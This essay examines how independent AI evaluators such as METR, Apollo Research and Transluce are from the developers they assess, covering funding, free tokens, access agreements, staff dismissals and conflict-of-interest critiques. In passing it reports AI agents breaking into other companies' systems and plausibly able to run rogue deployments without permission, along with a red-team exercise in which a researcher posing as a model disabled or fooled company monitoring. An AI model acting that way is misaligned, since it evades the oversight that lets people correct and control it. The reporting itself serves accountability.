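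Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that the network's interest in catastrophic risks would distract Congress from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also worried that the network's experts would promote licences for advanced AI, which only a few large companies could easily obtain. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of those links was Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated all three CSET grants for Open Philanthropy and was on Anthropic's board when the article appeared.

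Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that profit did not motivate the funder or its grantees. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller rivals that did not have to follow them. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that somewhat weakens Zwetsloot's reply. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed "ideological diversity".

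CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, said the centre had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. CSET's publications support the second point. For example, *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (July 2023) proposed a way to track and classify the harm that AI systems do.

The evidence that Open Philanthropy sought influence is strong. It stated openly in 2019 that it wanted to inform policies that could affect AI's long-term outcomes. The evidence that it sought influence to benefit AI companies is much weaker. Levine and Raji could both be right about licences, since a rule can cost leading companies money and still keep rivals out. The companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking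 winners". Congress has not passed a licensing law, so the critics cannot point to one that the network secured.

Later criticism concerned a different policy, limits on chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* discusses Horizon alongside these limits, which many people in effective altruism support. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy is close to it. Export limits can reduce American chip companies' sales, so support for them is poor evidence that the network works for the technology industry as a whole.

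### CSET's publications and its donors' interests

If corporate money had changed CSET's work, its publications might favour the donors. This is hard to test on licences, because OpenAI and Anthropic both pay into the AI Safety Fund but disagree about them, so a CSET report in favour of licences would have suited only one of the two companies. In other cases, a donor's commercial interest is at least a rough guide to what it would want.

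*Skating to Where the Puck Is Going* (2023) advised policymakers on how to anticipate and manage the risks of frontier AI. It came out of a workshop on those risks that CSET held with Google DeepMind. The company had a chance to influence which risks officials heard about, but drawing attention to the dangers of frontier models also invites regulation of them. Google was not yet on CSET's donor list, so the two were working together before any recorded gift.

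*Which Ties Will Bind?* (2024), by CSET's Sam Bresnick, examined how American technology companies' business in China could affect their decisions during an international conflict. Bresnick testified on the subject that November before a Senate subcommittee, where the report came up repeatedly. The subject is awkward for large technology companies. Microsoft and Google Research first appeared on CSET's donor list in 2024, and Apple, which depends heavily on Chinese factories, donated in 2025.

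In 2025, three CSET researchers argued in The Hill that a proposal to stop states from regulating AI would stifle innovation and could endanger national security. A company that sells AI across the country would usually prefer to avoid 50 different sets of state rules, so the article probably went against Google's commercial interest in the same year that Google.org gave CSET at least $1 million. However, the article may have appeared before the gift, and it expressed the researchers' own views. CSET says that it does not advocate for policies as an institution.

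Two of the three publications therefore seem to go against donors' interests, and it is unclear whether the third does. This is mild evidence that donors don't control what CSET publishes, but three publications are far too few to settle whether donors influence it. If corporate money had softened one CSET publication in five, a random sample of three would still contain none of the softened ones about half the time. These three are also not a random sample, since CSET chose to feature them in its annual reports.

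A better study could compare CSET's reports from before AI companies appeared on its donor list with later ones on the same subjects. CSET had published more than 250 reports by the end of 2023, before any AI company was listed. Readers who did not know the dates or the donors could rate how strictly each report's recommendations would regulate AI companies. The study would have to allow for changes in AI and in the government over the same years, and it would still miss any report that CSET never started because a donor might dislike it.

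## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator is independent if it can choose its questions, reach its findings and publish them without the assessed company being able to reward or punish it for the result. A company can reward or punish an evaluator through money, access to its models, control over what the evaluator publishes, or jobs for the evaluator's staff. Protection against one of these does little to protect against the others. METR, for example, takes no money from developers but depends heavily on their permission to examine unreleased models. Evaluators often need a company's help because the models, documents and staff they have to examine are inside it, whereas CSET can write about a company without its help.

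### How METR and Apollo Research pay their staff

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Donations provide most of METR's funding, and it states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts that frontier developers' employees make or direct. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the EU.

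Donations have paid for METR's fast growth. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors. According to METR's *Updates*, it later raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, puts METR's staff at about 35, so the new commitments come to roughly $2 million per employee. METR names many of its donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, but its public list has no amounts, so readers cannot tell how much METR depends on any one of them.

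Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI models, charges developers. Under its 2025 *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, it generally asks for a fair market fee, refuses any fee that depends on the outcome of the work, and requires staff with a financial interest in a company to stay out of that company's evaluation.

The best argument for Apollo's model is that fee income can grow with demand. If developers released 50 models a year and each needed a $300,000 evaluation, the evaluations would cost $15 million a year. If philanthropists were paying, the system could end when a few of them lost interest. Fees also make the companies that create the risk pay for testing, and an evaluator that charges full price owes its client nothing beyond the work.

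The ban on result-dependent fees stops the crudest pressure, such as a developer offering Apollo $300,000 for a clean report and $100,000 for a worrying one. The developer can still hire a different evaluator the next year, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could before the reform there. This puts less pressure on an evaluator with many clients. An evaluator with six clients paying equal fees would lose about 17% of its fee income if one left, while an evaluator with one client would lose all of it.

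METR's model removes that threat, because METR loses no fees if it writes a harsh report. METR also says independent funding lets it pursue the research it thinks most promising, which a client might not want to buy. But many AI safety donors give because they fear a catastrophe, so an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to raise money. That would push its findings in the opposite direction from a developer's fee.

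### Free tokens

Developers charge for their models by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. METR accepts free tokens from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Long tests of AI agents use a lot of tokens. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, the model gets 10 attempts at each, and each attempt uses 5 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the test would cost $100,000.

Free tokens for testing the donor's own model are hard to object to, because if METR paid full price, its supporters' money would go to the company it was examining. However, METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to pay for those tokens. Gyges argues that an organisation that accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not independent, even if it refuses cash.

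The objection is fair, but how much it matters depends on the value of the free tokens, which METR does not give on its funding page. For an organisation with $71 million in new commitments, tokens worth $500,000 a year would be a minor convenience, while $20 million a year would make them one of its largest sources of support. METR could settle the question by publishing what each company's tokens would have cost. It could probably also afford to buy the tokens it uses for its own engineering.

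### Apollo's grant from a fund that developers pay into

Apollo's norms, published in November 2025, also bar it from accepting "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Within weeks, the Frontier Model Forum named Apollo as a recipient of money from the AI Safety Fund, whose donors include OpenAI. Apollo now evaluates OpenAI's models from inside the company.

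A narrow reading of the rule allows the grant, because the fund is not a developer, philanthropists also pay into it, and the money was for a particular project on monitoring AI agents. But the rule presumably exists to stop developers from rewarding Apollo with gifts, and a gift can still be a reward if it passes through a fund. This is a greater concern now that the Forum manages the fund, because people from the four corporate donors hold most of the Forum's board seats.

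The timing may explain some of this. The fund opened its call for research on AI agents in late 2024, so Apollo may well have applied while the Meridian Institute was still in charge and before publishing its own norms. Outsiders do not know the size of the grant, how much of it came from companies, or whether Apollo considered its own rule before accepting. The grant seems to conflict with the purpose of the rule, but outsiders cannot tell whether Apollo broke it until Apollo explains how it treats pooled funds.

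### Commercial firms and government institutes

Some evaluators have a wider business relationship with the company they assess. Anthropic's outside evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI company Faculty supplies specialists to work inside Anthropic. Rzeczpospolita's *Firma, która kontroluje Anthopic, jest od niego podwójnie zależna* calls Faculty doubly dependent on Anthropic because Anthropic pays Faculty and also works with its owner. A critical report could therefore put more than Faculty's fee at risk. But a firm of Accenture's size can survive losing a client much more easily than a small nonprofit can.

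Government institutes get their core budgets from taxpayers, so a developer cannot threaten their staff's salaries. But without a legal right of access, the institutes may still need the developer's goodwill to see an unreleased model. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that supports strict AI rules, describes draft EU rules that would give the European Commission every level of access that a developer gives its own employees, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Under those rules, a developer that disliked a report could not respond by withdrawing access.

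### What METR saw inside four developers

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

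One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have flagged the researcher almost immediately if it had also been checking the researcher's notes, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to use the same tricks.

METR publicly reported that Anthropic's monitors had gaps, which is evidence against the view that it simply flatters developers. It also stressed that companies could still find and stop a large rogue deployment, which it would have had little reason to do if it were exaggerating danger to please its donors.

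Companies' freedom to refuse can affect what a report like this shows. METR could not legally require any company to take part, and the names of the four participants do not show whether another developer refused, or agreed at first and then withdrew. If companies can leave such an exercise without public notice, those that remain will tend to be the ones that expect to look good, and readers will get too favorable a picture of the industry. An evaluator could prevent this by naming every company it invited, but a nervous company might then refuse even to discuss taking part, which would leave the public knowing less.

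Confidentiality involves a similar trade-off. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels, from public to closely restricted. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model METR is testing, and they refer to it by a code name. Companies would be unlikely to share such models with an evaluator that leaked information. But the policy also covers METR's funding and relationships with developers, which readers need to know about to judge its independence.

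### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer let a team of outside evaluators, known in the field as embedded evaluators, work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as including a voluntary pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. By that description, a company could keep the pledge with either a two-week review of one model or a permanent team.

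Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that when Anthropic removes material from a METR report, METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees.

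METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. There are good reasons to check reports on biological weapons before release, but SecureBio has also received grants from the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic contributes to. Anthropic therefore has some influence over SecureBio's income as well as its publications.

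OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will run two assessments, on alignment and monitoring. According to the article, both focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

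Apollo and Transluce have made many of their terms public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details its agreement, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the main points of Apollo's.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Anthropic may remove narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
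| SecureBio at Anthropic | The subject of each narrow review | Anthropic must give permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, over six weeks | OpenAI may ask to remove any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |

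These differences could determine what the public learns. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitoring system missed 40 of 100 planted attacks by a model that only employees use. At Anthropic, METR could publish that number, perhaps without some technical details, but at OpenAI, Transluce could not. Transluce's unredacted report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would have to decide whether to act.

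Transluce has some protection against subtle forms of control by OpenAI. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it expects a broader assessment to follow in early 2027.

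Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving the members of some teams and for choosing which of its staff they may speak to. Mother Jones discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But Transluce's and Apollo's announcements confirm much of the criticism. Transluce's embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, although OpenAI may screen them for reasons such as security and conflicts of interest. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

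Conversations with staff matter because employees know about problems that were never written down. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that assessors may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. She also notes that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

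Apollo also cannot publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of an embarrassing truth. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Even the loosest of these arrangements leaves the company some control over what readers see. The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests that, in disputed cases, an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what is too dangerous to publish. The evaluator would still publish its conclusion and the reasons for any cuts.

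### The dismissals at OpenAI

A week before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a dispute over how freely a developer's staff may talk to evaluators became public at OpenAI. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

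Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he said that nobody told him what he had done wrong and that "talking to METR was my job." He said he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

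OpenAI gave a different account. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specific reasons.

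Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. An employee could share too much with an evaluator and also annoy managers by raising concerns, so both sides could be partly right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but the company did not clearly do so. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI then chose METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

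The dismissals could damage evaluation by making the remaining staff more cautious. An engineer who has watched colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with METR may answer an evaluator's questions but volunteer nothing. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. A written policy on what staff may tell embedded evaluators, with a promise not to punish anyone who follows it, would reduce the problem.

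### Rules for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations, has tried to set common standards with AEF-1, a list of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Evaluators can complete its checklist and publish it alongside a report. Two clauses deal directly with independence. Section 2.2 says that the company providing the AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including shares and simultaneous employment by the company or its direct competitors.

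The AI Evaluator Forum goes further for embedded evaluators in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories ask developers to rely on evaluators that keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings. They also ask that frontier developers not own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them.

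METR and Apollo appear to meet the conditions on ownership and result-dependent pay. Transluce's restrictions at OpenAI fall short of full editorial control in the ordinary sense. The condition on other business is harder for Accenture to meet, since Anthropic also works with it in other ways. Anthropic's own criteria are looser on this point. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but a large firm can do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it.

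METR also promises, in its conflict-of-interest policy, to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies. The policy addresses a problem in a small field, where few experts have no past or present ties to a developer. A reader who learns that one of six assessors used to work at OpenAI can look harder at that person's part of the work. But the coin-jar experiments suggested that readers who know about a conflict still don't know how far to adjust for it.

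### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that these standards give evaluators an appearance of independence they have not earned. Bak-Coleman starts with the people who run the Forum's member organisations. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at CSET and directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman argues that much of this field grew with funding from effective altruism.

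Overlapping careers, which are common in any small specialist field, make evaluators more likely to share assumptions, such as which dangers deserve attention. The overlap does not show that anyone changed a result. But using several evaluators for one developer offers less protection if they all trained at the same few places. The Forum partly accepts this in its letter, where it asks developers to include different viewpoints and let evaluators explain where they disagree.

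*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), his second article, examines AEF-1 itself. Its clearest objection is that the checklist's question about whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors covers only the period of the evaluation. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

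Bak-Coleman gives two examples from METR. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and was later credited on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not list his old job. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's link for this case leads to METR's disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist had no question about them.

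Section 2.4 of AEF-1 already requires evaluators to disclose any relevant conflict, which would surely include a pending job offer. But people who fill in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it. Adding a question about the past four years and another about current job talks would take almost no effort. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors already provide for "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before someone may move between two roles.

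Disclosure may not be enough when an evaluator is negotiating a salary with the company under review. Bak-Coleman describes a stricter model from two American heart associations, which let experts discuss recommendations that affect companies they have ties to, but not vote on them. Similarly, an evaluator with a job offer from Anthropic could explain how the company's systems work, while colleagues without an offer decide what the report concludes.

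He also points out that section 2.2 covers control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small investor may have none. But a rival gains when OpenAI looks careless, so readers of Goodfire's report would want to know about the investment.

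Bak-Coleman's other complaints include gaps in the rules on family and colleagues, and donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. This last problem is the hardest to fix through disclosure, because METR could disclose every past payment and friendship and still want Anthropic to give it access again next year.

He calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured". Capture in the strict sense does not apply to a private evaluator, and he has shown conflicts of interest and gaps in disclosure but has not shown that any findings were altered. His proposals to close those gaps are sound whether or not the evaluations are captured.

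### Gyges's objections to METR

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, also rejects the word "capture", but for the opposite reason. Gyges argues that METR was never a regulator and never meaningfully independent, so Anthropic had nothing to capture. Gyges wrote this in September 2026, after Amodei's proposal but before Anthropic published its terms.

Gyges considers personal relationships the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards for financial auditors.

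The best reply to concerns about social ties is that METR has published serious criticism of Anthropic despite them. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI could speed up its own development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR criticised the size and wording of a survey that Anthropic had relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

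One harsh review cannot show that friendships with Anthropic staff never soften METR's reports. Anthropic also benefits from an evaluator with a reputation for frankness, so it can tolerate some criticism. A finding that could delay an important model would be a much harder test. METR could reduce the concern by assigning people with close friends at one developer to assess a different one, though its staff of 35 limits its ability to do so.

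Gyges also complains about the small staff. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and six embedded evaluators can follow only a fraction of what they do. METR had the same problem at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, although they knew the agents had worse judgement than people. The $71 million should help METR hire, but Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors will still be generous. METR can investigate chosen questions in depth, but it would need many more people to supervise a whole company continuously.

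Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. A bank cannot expel a government inspector. Gyges argues that Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. According to CNA and UA.News, the October terms give METR strong publication rights but no right to continued access. Publicity offers some protection, because Anthropic would have to explain why it had removed an evaluator it had praised. But the company might prefer that embarrassment to a damaging report, and only a law or a binding contract could prevent it from ending METR's access.

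Gyges also notes that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR but concedes that this is impossible to prove. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees would not cover this funding, because it came from investors and passed through two other organisations.

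## Ties that run through investors and their foundations

METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, but some of its donors own shares in those companies or get money from people who do. These ties are indirect, meaning they pass through a third party. For example, an investor might give shares in a developer to a foundation, which sells some of them and donates the proceeds to an evaluator that tests the developer's models. The developer pays the evaluator nothing and may not know about the gift. But if the evaluator's report drives customers away, the foundation's remaining shares lose value.

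It is easy to find ties like this, because large AI companies have many investors and most rich donors own technology shares. How much one matters depends on:

- how much money reaches the recipient
- who controls that money
- how much the recipient depends on it
- whether the donor would gain from a particular finding

If a foundation has 1% of its assets in a developer and supplies 1% of an evaluator's budget, it has little reason or power to interfere with the evaluator. If both figures were 50%, readers would have good reason to worry.

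### Kevin Bass's claim about METR

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as an example. Two days later, Kevin Bass, a Substack author who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), called for Congress to investigate Anthropic and wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". According to Bass, Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares now worth more than $7.7 billion into the Good Ventures Foundation, which pays for most of a network of AI safety groups, including the organisations that fund METR. Bass concluded that METR had too much at stake to publish anything that would slow Anthropic's growth.

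Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* said that the post had nearly 5 million views and that Protos had not checked whether its claim was true. The timing made the allegation more damaging. According to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), Anthropic had just announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems.

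### The Anthropic shares

Protos, citing Forbes, reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit early in 2025, but it doesn't name the nonprofit. Forbes first valued the stake at $500 million and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion. That is the maximum under Forbes's estimate, but Bass presents it as the minimum. A 0.5% stake, for example, would be worth about $4.8 billion.

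Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in "our foundation" and bring him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. These replies confirm that the couple's philanthropy holds Anthropic shares, but not which legal entity does. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, is the obvious candidate. In its latest available tax filing, it reported $10.1 billion in assets and named hundreds of public stocks, but it grouped its private investments under general headings, so Anthropic does not appear by name.

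Bass also claims that the Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. That is probably wrong, even if Good Ventures holds them all. A tax filing already available in September is unlikely to reflect a price set in May. If the foundation's other assets are worth about $10 billion, the shares would be about 44% of the total if worth $7.7 billion and about 32% if worth $4.8 billion, still an unusually large holding in one company in either case.

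Moskovitz's reply answers the charge that he profits personally, but the conflict of interest remains. If the shares a foundation holds double in value, it can pay for more of the work its founders care about, and they may want that as much as other investors want money for themselves.

### What reached METR

Coefficient Giving, which investigates and recommends grants, is legally separate from Good Ventures, which pays for many of them. Semafor reports that most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune.

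METR names neither organisation in its public list of supporters, but the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, so it doesn't rule out money from them. The clearest link is the $10 million that Gyges traced to METR from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began to organise gifts from Moskovitz in 2026. METR does not date those recommendations, so some of that money may have been his too.

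Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, also made a grant in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent. METR's team worked there until it became independent, which it announced in September 2023, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR states that the money was kept apart from its own work. Even so, the grant could have helped METR's team indirectly. If it paid for $500,000 of other research that the centre had planned to fund itself, the centre could have spent its own $500,000 on evaluations instead. The centre's accounts from that time would show whether this happened, but a grant made before METR became independent gives the donor little influence over METR now.

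| Money | Amount | Share of METR's $71 million in recent commitments |
|---|---|---|
| From Coefficient, through the RAND programme | $10 million | 14% |
| From the Audacious Project's donors, announced in 2024 | about $17 million | Separate, earlier money |
| On the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation | METR gives no figure | Unknown |

Adding the $17 million to the $71 million lowers the RAND money's share to about 11% of the total. METR collected the $71 million in commitments over six months, and donors may have meant them to last for years. Protos nevertheless doubles that figure to get an annual rate of $142 million, which would make METR look richer and the RAND money less important.

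METR could survive losing 14% of its recent commitments, though the loss would be noticeable. Coefficient also can't withdraw the money as easily as a direct donor could, because it passes through RAND. But this is only the funding that outsiders can trace. METR could give a firmer answer by publishing how much each donor gave and asking its largest donors whether they own shares in a frontier developer. Following the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist would not lead METR to do this. Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with a hypothetical family in which the father invests in an AI company and his charity funds the evaluator.

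METR states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". The first statement contradicts the claim about a payroll. The second is only an aim, and readers can't check whether METR meets it without the funding amounts.

Two other groups have closer ties to Coefficient than METR does. Coefficient gave one of them, Redwood Research, $36 million in November 2025, and Redwood later helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Berger told Semafor that this kind of safety work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Redwood's findings embarrassed OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, so a critic could argue that they served the funder's investment in Anthropic, though that would not show that Redwood exaggerated anything.

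The other is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporting on AI. Bass accuses it of spreading fear with the same money. Coefficient's grant database lists two direct awards to Tarbell totalling $3.7 million. Tarbell denies that its donors control its reporting but acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Bass's evidence for financial dependence is therefore much stronger for Tarbell than for METR, although his case focuses on METR.

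### Whether METR needs Anthropic to succeed

Bass thinks METR's staff know where their money comes from and would protect it even if nobody ordered them to. But the amount they would protect by softening a report looks small.

Suppose METR published a finding that cut Anthropic's value by 10%. If Anthropic shares made up 44% of Good Ventures' assets, the foundation would lose about 4.4% of its wealth. If Coefficient then cut all its funding by the same percentage, and RAND passed the cut on in full, METR's $10 million would shrink by $440,000, or about 0.6% of its recent commitments. METR would very likely lose more if it were caught softening a report. The larger risk is that a donor who disliked the report would stop giving altogether, but Bass offers no evidence that any donor has threatened this.

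He also writes that if Anthropic failed, many of METR's funders would fail too. Good Ventures would still have its other assets, perhaps $10 billion. Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, and Good Ventures could cover that much every year for several years.

Another problem is that almost any finding would fit Bass's theory. If METR reassures the public about Anthropic's models, he can say it is protecting the shares. If METR warns that the models are dangerous, he can say it is feeding what he calls the "AI Doom Machine", which in his view creates excitement about the models and demand for rules that would favour Anthropic. Someone who alleges bias should be able to say what result would count against the allegation.

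METR's findings do not clearly favour Anthropic's investors. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the company's February risk report. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR credited much of the speed-up to AI itself. An investor could welcome this because faster progress may mean better products, or fear it because it may lead to stricter rules. When the donor's interest is this unclear, critics cannot infer much from whether a finding was harsh or mild.

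Anthropic has more direct influence over METR than any foundation does, because it supplies free tokens and decides whether METR may keep working inside the company. Losing that access would hurt METR's work immediately, whereas a fall in Anthropic's value would affect METR's budget slowly, if at all. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

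### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR lists the fund's recommendations among its sources of support. Tallinn's money takes a shorter route than Moskovitz and Tuna's, which goes through Coefficient and RAND, so he may find it easier to stop the funding.

Tallinn may also have a stronger personal interest than Moskovitz, who says that his own Anthropic shares sit in a foundation. If Tallinn holds some of his shares personally, a rise in their value makes him richer. But he has spent years paying for work on the dangers of AI and is one of the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic donors. He may care more about an accurate warning than about his return.

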